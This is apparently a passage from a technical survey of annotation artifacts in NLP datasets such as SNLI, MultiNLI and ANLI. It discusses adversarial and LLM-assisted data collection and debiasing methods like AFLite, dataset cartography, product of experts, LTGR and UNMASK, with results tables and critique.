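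"Adversarial NLI" collected its data in three rounds, in which workers tried to write examples that a model would get wrong. The first round used BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The second used a group of RoBERTa models that had also trained on FEVER and the first round's examples, and the third added the second round's examples to the training data. Workers needed an average of 3.4 attempts per passage in the first round and 6.4 in each of the other two. The training set has 162,865 examples, including those the model got right, but the test set contains only checked examples that had fooled the model.

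The old cues no longer predict the labels in this test set, though new ones do. The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa models on the test examples from each round, where guessing would score 33.3%.

| Training data and input | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI, hypothesis only | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% |
| ANLI, hypothesis only | 51.0% | 42.6% | 41.5% |
| ANLI, both texts | 71.3% | 43.3% | 43.0% |

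A classifier that read only the hypotheses and was trained on SNLI and MultiNLI did no better than guessing on ANLI. After training on ANLI's own hypotheses, it beat guessing by 8 to 18 points, so these hypotheses contain their own cues to the label. In the second and third rounds, a model that also read the passage did hardly any better. Nie and colleagues take this to mean that the test examples are very hard. The result also means that nearly all of this model's success in those rounds could have come from the hypotheses alone.

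Writers' personal habits may also play a part. The researchers reserved some workers for the test set and report a negligible difference on their examples. RoBERTa, trained on all the datasets, scored 53.7% on the whole test set and 49.7% on the reserved workers' examples. Before it had trained on ANLI or FEVER, the scores were 31.1% and 31.4%. The four-point gap appeared only after the model had trained on the other workers' writing, and BERT's scores changed similarly. The gap is smaller than the drops on OpenBookQA but not obviously negligible.

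#### Side effects

An adversarial test is hardest for the model that workers were trying to fool. On the second round's test examples, the type of RoBERTa model they had targeted scored 19.3%, well below guessing. BERT, an older and generally weaker model, scored 32.6% after training on similar data. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar disadvantage for the targeted model on ANLI and on an adversarial set of reading questions. How models rank on such a test therefore depends partly on which model the builders targeted.

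The examples can also test something other than inference. Nie and colleagues analysed 500 examples from each round and found that 58% required outside knowledge, such as the fact that Rwanda has no coast. A model may fail on these because it lacks the fact, even if it handles inference well. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue more generally that adversarial tests guarantee low scores for current models but obscure the abilities that researchers want to measure.

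The evidence on training with adversarial data is mixed. Nie and colleagues replaced part of a mixture of SNLI and MultiNLI with the same amount of ANLI data. Accuracy on ANLI's second-round development examples rose from 26.1% to 42.9%, and accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI stayed within half a point. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a better-controlled comparison by randomly assigning workers to write questions with or without a model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on a varied set of other tests.

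Bowman and colleagues also found that 8,500 examples sampled from ANLI's training data helped slightly less with SuperGLUE than the same number from MultiNLI. But they sampled from a version that includes all of SNLI and MultiNLI, so only about 15% of their examples would have come from adversarial collection, and the result is weak evidence about that method.

ANLI does seem to offer fewer surface clues than MultiNLI, even to recent models, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found by deleting nouns.

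### Changing an example as little as possible

A minimal edit is a small change to an existing example, often one that reverses its label. For instance, an editor can turn "The film was amazing" into "The film was far from amazing". The two sentences share most of their words, including "amazing", but have different labels, so a model that relies on "amazing" alone will get one of them wrong.

Gardner and colleagues worked out when edits like these would remove the link between a single word and a label. They imagine an editor who draws examples at random from a biased dataset, changes them, and puts the results in a new dataset. Two probabilities matter for each word:

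- The edit sensitivity s is the probability that the edit changed the label, given that the edited text contains the word.
- The flip probability e is the probability that the edit adds the word where it was missing or removes it where it was present.

They assume that these probabilities are independent of each other and of the words in the text. They prove that the word is then equally common under both labels in the new dataset only if the original data was unbiased, s = 1/2, or e = 1.

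The reason is easiest to see with film reviews. Let p be the share of positive reviews among the originals that contain "amazing". Let w be the share of edited reviews with the word that already had it before the edit. In Gardner and colleagues' model of bias, reviews without the word are evenly split between the labels, so a newly added "amazing" brings no bias with it. The share of positive reviews among the edited ones with "amazing" is then:

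P(positive | "amazing") = 1/2 + w (p − 1/2) (1 − 2s)

The second term is zero exactly when p = 1/2, e = 1 or s = 1/2. If p = 1/2, there was no bias to remove. If e = 1, every "amazing" in the new dataset is newly added, so w = 0. Editors would have to insert every missing word into every review and delete every word already there, which is impossible in practice. The remaining option is s = 1/2, which means changing the label half the time.

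Suppose that 90 of 100 reviews containing "amazing" are positive, and that editors always keep the word:

| Share of edits that change the label | Positive among the 100 edited reviews | Positive among all 200, with the originals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 100% | 10% | 50% |

Within the edited reviews, changing every label reverses the bias without reducing it. The half-flip condition applies only to these reviews, as the last column shows. If a developer also trains on the originals, changing every label works better for the words that editors leave in place, because each of those words then occurs once with each label.

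Gardner and colleagues describe their assumptions as very strong and not realistic for edits made by people. An editor changes a label by changing particular words, so the label and those words do not vary independently. If editors often make reviews negative by inserting "terrible", that word will become a new artifact, even if the other words are well balanced across labels. Gardner and colleagues therefore treat the result as a guideline. Editors should change the label about half the time, regardless of which words they edit, and dataset builders should check the new data for word-label correlations as it comes in.

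They checked the theory against an earlier project's edited versions of two datasets, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and IMDb (positive and negative film reviews). In BoolQ, the median word had an edit sensitivity of 0.429, close to one half. Many words in the original questions were significantly associated with "yes", but almost none in the edited questions were significantly associated with either answer. In IMDb, every edit changed the label, so every word had a sensitivity of 1, and the edited reviews showed as many strong associations as the originals.

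Both results match the formula. With s = 0.429, the factor 1 − 2s is 0.14, so about a seventh of the original bias should remain for words that editors keep. With s = 1, the factor is −1, so the bias should be just as large but in the opposite direction. Two datasets are a small test of the theory, especially as they differ in task and text length. The average sensitivity in BoolQ was 0.348, lower than the median, so some words probably kept more of their bias, even if they were too rare for the test to show it.

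### Language models as writers

Language models can now write whole datasets at little cost. Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's instructions to three models, and each wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises, which produced about 134,000 training examples per model. The table compares the models' hypotheses with SNLI's for the same premises. The last column shows how often the researchers agreed with the intended label in a sample of 300 examples.

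| Writer | Hypothesis-only accuracy, word-counting classifier | Hypothesis-only accuracy, BERT | Agreement with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's crowdworkers | 64% | 72% | 92.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 86% | 83.7% |
| Llama 2 | 85% | 91% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% | 94.3% |

GPT-4's labels were at least as accurate as the crowdworkers', but the label could be predicted from the hypothesis alone far more often in its examples. Someone who checked only whether each example was correct would have judged GPT-4's dataset the best of the four.

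Much of the difference comes from repetition. In their earlier paper, Proebsting and Poliak report that the phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of them. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often. These sentences are correct, since a person who is hiking or playing the guitar on stage is not swimming in a pool. A human worker could also reuse one phrase, but thousands of workers are unlikely to choose the same one.

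Several features of the procedure may explain the uniformity. Each dataset had only one writer, a model, which received the same prompt for every premise. The model also had no record of its previous answers, so it could not have followed a warning against reusing sentences like the one given to SNLI's workers.

The settings for choosing words probably contributed too. A language model produces text by repeatedly drawing the next word, or part of a word, at random according to the probability it assigns each option. Proebsting and Poliak used a temperature of 0.75, which makes likely words even likelier, and excluded the least likely options, which together accounted for about 10% of the probability. They chose these settings to balance variety with reproducibility. They did not try other settings or prompts, so the experiment cannot separate these causes. All three models date from 2023,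 and newer ones may write differently.

### Dividing the work between model and worker

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, had a language model write the examples and people judge them. Unlike Proebsting and Poliak, they gave the model different examples to imitate each time. Their method has four steps:

1. They trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI and found the quarter of the examples on which its confidence in the right label varied most during training. They call these examples ambiguous. For each one, they added the four examples with the same label that the network represented most similarly. Such groups often shared a pattern of reasoning.
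2. They gave each group to GPT-3, which wrote five new pairs of a premise and a hypothesis. From a group that included a 5% chance of being free of defects and a 95% chance of having one, GPT-3 produced the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied".
3. A program removed obvious failures, such as copies, and kept the half of the pairs that seemed most ambiguous to RoBERTa.
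4. Two crowdworkers independently labelled each remaining pair. They could also revise or discard it.

The third step needs a measure that works without a label. Liu and colleagues saved a copy of RoBERTa after each pass through MultiNLI and had every copy judge the new pair x. If p_k(y | x) is the probability that copy k gives to label y, the score is:

σ(x) = the largest value, over the three labels y, of the standard deviation of p_k(y | x) across the copies

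For example, if three copies give contradiction a probability of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, the standard deviation for that label is 0.33. If all three give it 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.

The finished dataset has 107,885 examples, of which workers revised only 3.54%. Liu and colleagues kept revisions to a minimum because workers who edited more freely in trials often brought back the familiar artifacts. GPT-3 was poor at writing contradictions, which make up only 15% of the data. This doesn't make the labels less accurate, because workers assigned them after reading the finished pair.

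With equal numbers of each label, a fastText classifier given only the hypotheses scored 41.6% on WANLI, compared with 49.6% on a MultiNLI sample of the same size. Given only the premises, it scored 42.9% on WANLI. A premise-only classifier couldn't beat chance on MultiNLI, where each premise comes with all three labels, but GPT-3 wrote a new premise for every WANLI example. Some words were still associated with particular labels in WANLI. Apart from "not" and "no", they were mostly different from MultiNLI's and harder to explain, such as "second" and "was". Liu and colleagues suggest that the prompts may be responsible, because they used slightly different wording and examples for each label.

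WANLI also did better as training data, unlike the alternatives that Bowman and colleagues tried. A RoBERTa model trained on WANLI beat one trained on MultiNLI, which is almost four times as large, on all eight outside tests. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 89.3% on HANS and from 32.4% to 41.1% on ANLI.

It is unclear which part of the method produced the benefit, because Liu and colleagues could not afford to build further datasets that each left out one step. The varied prompts may have prevented the repetition that Proebsting and Poliak found. The choice of ambiguous examples may matter as much, since Gardner and colleagues found far fewer word-label correlations among SNLI's ambiguous examples than in a random sample of the same size. The filter also favoured pairs that had been difficult for a RoBERTa model, and the main tests used the same type of model, so the benefit for other models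 could be smaller.

### Crowdworkers who use language models

A worker asked to write a hypothesis can now get one from a chatbot, so a dataset may contain machine-written text without its builders' knowledge. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 said they had seen answers written by language models.

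This figure counts researchers who noticed at least one case, not workers who use such models. Researchers worried about the problem were probably more likely to take part, while others may have missed cases. Among respondents with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience, 60% reported cases. For a more direct estimate, Velutharambath and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform, said they used language models for open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers surveyed also admitted using generative AI for some of their own survey answers.

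The 44 researchers mostly relied on weak evidence. The most common signs were a style that seemed typical of AI and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 researchers. Fourteen noticed that different workers gave very similar answers. Only five used automatic detectors, which are unreliable, particularly when a person has edited the text.

Most of the 44 had expected the problem, and 31 had taken precautions. About two thirds of these warned workers not to use language models, and about a third disabled copying and pasting. Workers can easily ignore a warning, and they can retype a chatbot's answer if they can't paste it. After collecting the data, 25 of the 44 removed suspicious answers, which may also remove honest work by people who write quickly or in a formal style.

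Neither the survey nor Proebsting and Poliak's experiment measured how much undisclosed model use strengthens a dataset's artifacts. Workers who use several models or edit the output would add some variety. One survey respondent preferred working with a small in-house group and checking its answers regularly. That makes undisclosed use easier to control, but it brings back the problem of a few prolific writers.

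## Correcting for artifacts after collection

Researchers found the artifacts in SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER only after the datasets were in wide use, and replacing hundreds of thousands of examples is expensive. Many have therefore tried to correct for the artifacts by deleting examples, reducing their influence in training, or adding new ones that break the pattern.

### Deleting easy examples

The simplest filter would delete every training example that a hypothesis-only classifier labels correctly. Gururangan and colleagues doubted that this would work. Suppose that 1,000 hypotheses contain "no", and that 800 are contradictions, 100 are neutral and 100 are entailments. A classifier that has learned to associate "no" with contradiction labels all 1,000 as contradictions, so the filter deletes the 800 it gets right. The remaining 200 are all neutral or entailments, so "no" now predicts those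 two labels instead. To make "no" equally common under all three labels, the filter would have to keep 100 of the contradictions.

Easy examples can also teach a model something true. The word "animal" often signals entailment in SNLI, but a dog is an animal, and a model might not learn this if the filter deletes all such pairs. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggested balancing artifacts across the labels instead of removing them.

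AFLite, short for Lightweight Adversarial Filtering, deletes examples in small batches and measures the data again after each one. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for a dataset of common-sense questions. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it on SNLI and other datasets. It has four steps:

1. Train RoBERTa on a random tenth of the data and set that tenth aside. Use the trained network to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers.
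2. Split the remaining examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and have it label the other.
3. Give each example a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were correct. Only classifiers that did not train on the example count.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, if their scores also reach a threshold. Return to step 2, and stop when too few examples reach the threshold or the dataset is down to a chosen size.

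Retraining the classifiers partly addresses the objection about "no". If the first batches removed most of the contradictions containing the word, the next classifiers would learn to associate it with the other labels, and the method would delete examples that fit this new pattern next. The method also needs no list of known artifacts. But it cannot distinguish an artifact from a real regularity, so it is as likely to remove pairs like "dog" and "animal" as pairs that depend on "nobody".

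AFLite reduced SNLI from 550,000 examples to 182,000. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the full set, on the filtered set and on a random set of the same size, then tested it on the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading:

| Hypothesis made of | Full SNLI | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the premise, in any order | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| An unbroken sequence from the premise | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
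| A complete phrase or clause from the premise | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |

Training on the filtered set gave better scores than training on the full set, with only a third as many examples, although the last two scores are below the 50% expected from guessing. Scores varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points for the filtered set in the last row. On seven other groups of test examples, covering areas such as logic, word meaning and spelling noise, filtering changed accuracy by between −2.7 and +2.1 points, so the benefit was mostly limited to word overlap. After further training on ANLI, the model first trained on the filtered set also scored 0.8 to 6.6 points higher on all three rounds.

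Filtering the evaluation data as well lowered accuracy on SNLI from 92% to 62%, while people still did well. Le Bras and colleagues conclude that the original scores were inflated. However, the method itself causes part of this drop. It deletes examples whose labels a classifier can predict from RoBERTa's representations, so the remaining examples are hard for RoBERTa whether the deleted ones were easy because of artifacts or because the inference was simple.

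### Sorting examples by how a model learns them

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, sorted examples by recording how a model's answers changed during training. After each pass e through the data, they noted the probability p_e that the model gave to the correct label y of example x. Two numbers summarise these records:

confidence = average of p_e(y | x) over the passes

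variability = standard deviation of p_e(y | x) over the passes

Three invented examples show the kinds of result:

| Probability of the correct label after each pass | Confidence | Variability | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
| 0.20, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | Ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.02 | Hard to learn |

"Ambiguous" here describes the model's behaviour, not whether a person would find the sentence unclear. Most examples in SNLI are easy to learn. Many of the hard ones were mislabelled, so filters that keep only what a model gets wrong risk keeping mislabelled examples.

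The researchers trained new RoBERTa models on the third of each dataset with the highest variability:

| Training data and test | All examples | Random third | Most ambiguous third |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, own test set | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.2% |
| SNLI, outside test | 61.8% | 60.4% | 63.5% |
| MultiNLI, own matched set | 90.2% | 89.8% | 90.1% |
| MultiNLI, outside test | 65.0% | 64.6% | 66.9% |
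| WinoGrande, own validation set | 79.7% | 73.3% | 78.7% |
| WinoGrande, outside test | 86.0% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

Two thirds of the data were apparently unnecessary, and leaving them out raised scores on the outside tests by 1.6 to 1.9 points. These gains are small, and the tests were not designed to target the particular artifacts of SNLI or MultiNLI. On WinoGrande, training on a third of the data chosen with AFLite gave 76.8% on the validation set and 86.6% on the outside test, and training on the ambiguous third gave better results.

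A model needs some easy examples too. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most ambiguous examples in WinoGrande, training failed if those examples made up less than a quarter of the dataset, and the model did no better than always giving the same answer. Replacing a few of the ambiguous examples with easy ones fixed this but somewhat reduced accuracy on the outside test.

The method also appears to reduce artifacts. Gardner and colleagues compared ambiguous SNLI examples with random ones. After balancing the labels, they found that both slight and strong correlations between words and labels were rarer among the ambiguous examples, even though variability doesn't take individual words into account. They did not test whether having fewer of these correlations is why models trained on ambiguous examples do better on other data.

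They also find it "somewhat unsatisfying" to discard a whole example because of one biased feature. "Nobody" occurs almost only in contradictions in SNLI, so a filter could remove nearly every sentence that contains it. This would keep a model trained on the remaining data from learning a bias about "nobody", but also from learning what the word does in a sentence.

### Giving easy examples less influence

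A developer can change how much the model learns from each example instead of deleting any. Two common methods start by training a bias-only model, which can use only the suspected shortcut. For natural language inference, this is often a hypothesis-only classifier.

In reweighting, each example's error is multiplied by

weight = 1 − p

where p is the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. Suppose that 1,000 examples contain "not", that 900 of them are contradictions, and that the bias-only model has learned these shares. With two labels, each contradiction gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the 100 exceptions gets 0.9. Both groups then have a total weight of 90, so "not" no longer favours either label. The leakage-neutral weights for the Quora pairs produce the same balance, but they do not reduce the total influence of the biased examples.

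With three labels, the correction is incomplete. If the exceptions are split evenly between neutral and entailment, each of those labels has a p of 0.05, and its examples get a weight of 0.95. Contradictions then have 49% of the total weight, down from 90% but still more than an even one-third share.

In a product of experts, the main model trains together with the finished bias-only model. The training procedure multiplies their probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1. If b is the bias-only model's probability and m the main model's, the combined prediction is:

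P(y) = b(y) m(y) / Σ_k b(k) m(k)

Training reduces the error of the main and bias-only models' combined prediction but adjusts only the main model. If the bias-only model already assigns contradiction a probability of 0.9 because of the word "not", the main model can improve the prediction only by using other information. After training, the developer uses only the main model.

The simple word-weight classifier from the discussion of gradient starvation shows the effect. It again has one rare word that occurs in ten of the contradictions and another that occurs in ten of the exceptions. The table gives the size of the first change to each word's weight, when the main model still gives both labels 0.5:

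| Word | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | +400 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare word in contradictions | +5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Rare word in exceptions | −5 | −4.5 | −9 |

Under a product of experts, the 900 contradictions each push the weight on "not" up by 0.1 and the 100 exceptions each push it down by 0.9, so the pushes cancel out. The main model starts by learning from the exceptions, which an ordinary model would do only after learning the shortcut.

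Both methods depend on a good choice of bias-only model. A hypothesis-only classifier cannot represent word overlap, for example, so using it does not directly discourage the main model from relying on that shortcut. The bias-only model may also capture features that are useful for the task. The word "not" is often necessary for a contradiction, and if the main model has learned to rely on the bias-only model to handle it, the main model may miss it once the bias-only model is removed.

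### Softening the target

Du and colleagues developed a method called LTGR (Long-Tailed distribution Guided Regularizer) that needs no bias-only model. They first trained an ordinary model, the teacher, and gave every training example a shortcut score b between 0 and 1. The score combines two measures:

- whether either of the two words that most influenced the teacher is in the head of the LMI distribution
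- how similar the teacher's word attributions were after the first pass and at the end of training, provided that its answer was the same

They then trained a second model of the same design, the student, partly to imitate the teacher. The higher the shortcut score, the less certain the teacher's answer became. If t_j is the teacher's probability for label j, the softened probability is:

s_j = t_j^(1 − b) / Σ_k t_k^(1 − b)

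The student's loss combines the cross-entropy H, a measure of the mismatch between its prediction m and a target, for the correct label y and for the softened answer s:

loss = (1 − α) H(y, m) + α H(s, m), with α = 0.8

This is equivalent to training on a single target that is 20% the correct label and 80% the softened answer. Suppose that the teacher gives the correct label 0.90 and each of the others 0.05:

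| Shortcut score b | Softened probability of the correct label | Student's target for the correct label | Student's target for each other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

The student is therefore less likely to become very confident about an example that seems to contain a shortcut. The correct label is still the most probable one, which may be why LTGR loses no accuracy on ordinary tests.

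Du and colleagues compared the methods using BERT with an extra network layer on top, and averaged the results of three runs. They also tried ordering the training data so that the examples the bias-only model found easiest came first. For the last row, they randomly shuffled the shortcut scores among the examples.

| Method | MultiNLI | MultiNLI, hard subset | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.20% | 75.38% | 52.17% |
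| Reweighting | 83.54% | 76.83% | 57.30% |
| Product of experts | 82.19% | 77.08% | 58.57% |
| Easy examples first | 81.03% | 76.97% | 56.39% |
| LTGR | 84.39% | 77.12% | 58.03% |
| LTGR with random scores | 84.18% | 73.66% | 55.28% |

The first three alternatives gained on the harder tests but lost up to three points on MultiNLI, while LTGR improved slightly on all three tests. On FEVER, LTGR raised accuracy on the first symmetric test set from 54.0% to 57.9%. The product of experts gained about as much there but lowered accuracy on ordinary FEVER by almost three points. All of these improvements are modest, and even the best method on HANS scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

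The random scores contain no information about which examples have shortcuts, yet they produced 3.1 points of LTGR's 5.9-point gain on HANS. So about half of the gain does not depend on finding shortcuts. That half could come from imitating a less confident teacher or from variation between training runs. A better HANS score does not by itself show that a method of this kind has removed the shortcuts it targets, particularly since LTGR's scores are based on words and HANS tests for overlap between sentences.

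The hard subset gives better evidence that the scores help. The real scores raised accuracy there by 1.7 points, while random scores lowered it by the same amount. Softening the wrong examples probably hurts accuracy because it weakens the exceptions from which a model could learn more than the shortcut. Using either half of the score alone produced most of the improvement, with about 76.5% accuracy on the hard subset.

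LTGR was much less effective against the planted quotation mark. Without LTGR, DistilBERT labelled every marked example as entailment. LTGR raised its accuracy to 30% on the marked contradictions and 18% on the marked neutral examples, so the model still mostly followed the mark.

### How far balancing can go

If filtering and reweighting both aim to make features uninformative, it matters how many features they should cover. Schwartz and Stanovsky, who warn against balancing either too few or too many, give the example of a training set with four short reviews:

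| Review | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model could learn the meaning of "not", but it could also memorise the word pairs. A model that has memorised "very good" as positive will misclassify "not very good" and have no basis for classifying "good" alone.

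Balancing the pairs as well would mean adding each review again with the opposite label. Then "very good" would be positive half the time, and no model could learn anything from the data. The same happens in a real dataset if its builders balance every combination of words up to the length of the longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove all the artifacts and keep the useful information.

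They expect filters to move towards the harmful extreme as models improve, because a stronger model can detect subtler patterns and a filter based on it deletes more examples. They describe an arms race in which builders filter a dataset until models do badly on it, and larger models then solve it within a year or two. On WinoGrande, for instance, the best score rose from 79% to 90%. A filter based on a fully capable model would keep only examples whose labels that model could not predict.

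They also want models to keep default assumptions about facts, not only about words like "amazing". A question about who is president of the United States usually refers to the current president, not the one in 2019 or in a television series. A dataset balanced across all possible contexts would give a model no reason to prefer the usual answer. They make an exception for default assumptions that are social stereotypes, which they think developers have good reason to discourage.

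These arguments are persuasive against balancing as a complete solution, but weaker against partial balancing. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that partial balancing can improve results on new data.

They suggest adding contexts such as sarcasm and letting models decline to answer or ask the user for more information. They also propose relying less on large training sets. A general language model can often do a task from instructions or a few examples, so builders could put their effort into larger test sets instead. This avoids training on thousands of artifacts, but even a few examples in a prompt may encourage a shortcut, as GPT-3's results with MultiNLI examples suggest.

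### Counterfactuals written by language models

Adding examples with the opposite label is another way to balance a feature, and language models have made this cheaper. In December 2025, Román Jaimes published a method for SNLI that keeps the hypothesis and changes the premise. In one example, the hypothesis "The boys are outside" followed from a premise about two boys on a trampoline. The new premise puts the trampoline indoors, so the hypothesis now contradicts it.

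To find suitable hypotheses, he ranked two-word phrases with a version of LMI that uses the logarithm of the count:

score(phrase, label) = log(count of phrase with label) × log [ p(label | phrase) / p(label) ]

Ordinary LMI ranked "in the" first for contradiction, although only 42% of the phrase's uses were in contradictions. The new score ranked "nobody is" first.

For each label, he sampled examples that contained the top 20 phrases. GPT-5 mini then edited the premises so that entailments became contradictions, contradictions became entailments, and neutral examples became one of the two. He kept only the edited examples that both GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted, which gave him 14,631 new training examples. Each phrase now occurred equally often with two conflicting labels.

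He then trained ELECTRA-Small, a network already trained on SNLI, for three more passes. To keep it from forgetting the original task, he mixed the original and edited pairs with an equal number of random SNLI examples, choosing new ones for each pass. He tested it on 468 further pairs and measured consistency, the share of pairs in which the model got both versions right.

| Further training | SNLI | Accuracy on the pairs | Consistency |
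|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Original and edited pairs only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Pairs mixed with random SNLI examples | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Mixing in ordinary examples prevented most of the damage to the SNLI score. The improvement in consistency adds little to what the accuracy already shows. Román Jaimes takes the gap between 81.6% accuracy and 63.5% consistency as a sign that the model was often right for the wrong reasons. But a model with that accuracy whose errors were spread independently over the pairs would have a consistency of 0.816², or 67%. The same calculation for the improved model gives 82%.

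The main limitation is that the same procedure made both the training pairs and the test pairs, and there were no results on HANS, ANLI or any other outside dataset. The model may therefore have partly adapted to the way GPT-5 mini edits sentences. Pairs with an edited premise were also never labelled neutral, so any recognisable trace of editing would rule out that label. The experiment did not check whether the editing had introduced this artifact.

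### Proposing shortcuts and testing them

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) built an automatic procedure that searches the data for correlations and then tests whether a trained model relies on each one. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MultiNLI.

The researchers first gave GPT-4o 5,000 examples in small batches, without their labels, and had it suggest superficial patterns. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for an example, such as a check for whether the hypothesis contains "not", "never" or a similar word. The researchers removed faulty and duplicate suggestions, which left 172 of the original 625. They kept patterns that were significantly associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, then selected the ten with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision.

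For the causal test, GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the label. If the classifier relied on the pattern, removing it should lower the probability the classifier assigns to the associated label. The table shows five of the ten patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern.

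| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average change in the label's probability | Models judged to rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 points | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 points | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 points | BERT, RoBERTa |
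| "All" or "always" in one sentence, "no" or "never" in the other | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 points | BERT |
| "All" or "always" in the premise, "no" or "never" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 points | Neither |

BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The procedure found word overlap, negation and length without prior information about them, which is good evidence that it can detect known artifacts.

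Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as proof that a strong correlation need not affect a model, but the evidence is weak. They had only 27 different edited examples for that pattern, compared with 421 for negation, and the average drop was almost as large as for negation. With a bigger sample, the drop might well have been significant.

The size of the other effects is also uncertain. When an example contained several patterns, GPT-4o tried to remove them together, so the figure for one pattern may include the effects of others. Removing word overlap means rephrasing a sentence, which can make an inference harder for any reader. In a check of 50 rewritten MultiNLI examples, the label had shifted slightly in five, from entailment or contradiction towards neutral. A model that correctly accounted for such a shift would assign a lower probability to the original label even if it had used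 no shortcut.

Finally, the researchers used the confirmed patterns to correct the models. The code groups the training data by label and by whether a pattern is present, so nobody has to annotate the groups by hand. Of the methods they tried on MultiNLI, a product of experts with extra weight for the rarer groups worked best on HANS. It raised BERT's score from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT lost at most 1.2 points on MultiNLI. On two of the three kinds of misleading HANS pairs, the corrected BERT was still right only 19% and 35% of the time.

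Much of this improvement is possible without the elaborate search. With a plain product of experts, BERT scored 63.8% on HANS using patterns from UNMASK and 60.5% using a list of the ten words with the highest PMI. The PMI score comes from a single run, and the UNMASK score is an average of three runs that differed widely. On the misleading pairs with shared words in any order, the three UNMASK runs scored 37%, 51% and 75%, compared with 40% for the PMI list. Differences of a few points on HANS, including those between the methods that Du and colleagues compared, therefore mean little without several runs.

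The search helped more with a dataset of toxic comments, where classifiers are known to associate mentions of certain groups with toxicity. UNMASK found patterns that covered six of the dataset's eight annotated groups, whereas the PMI list contained only insults. Retraining BERT's last layer on balanced groups raised the lowest accuracy for any group from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier project had reached 70.1% with groups labelled by hand.

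UNMASK can find only patterns that fit into a line of code, which excludes most differences in topic or style. The corrected models date from 2018 and 2019. Its causal test doesn't show whether a model should use a pattern. For toxic comments, the largest effect came from words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered the probability of toxicity that BERT assigned by 67 points. The procedure listed these words as a spurious shortcut, although most people would consider an insult a good reason to call a comment toxic.
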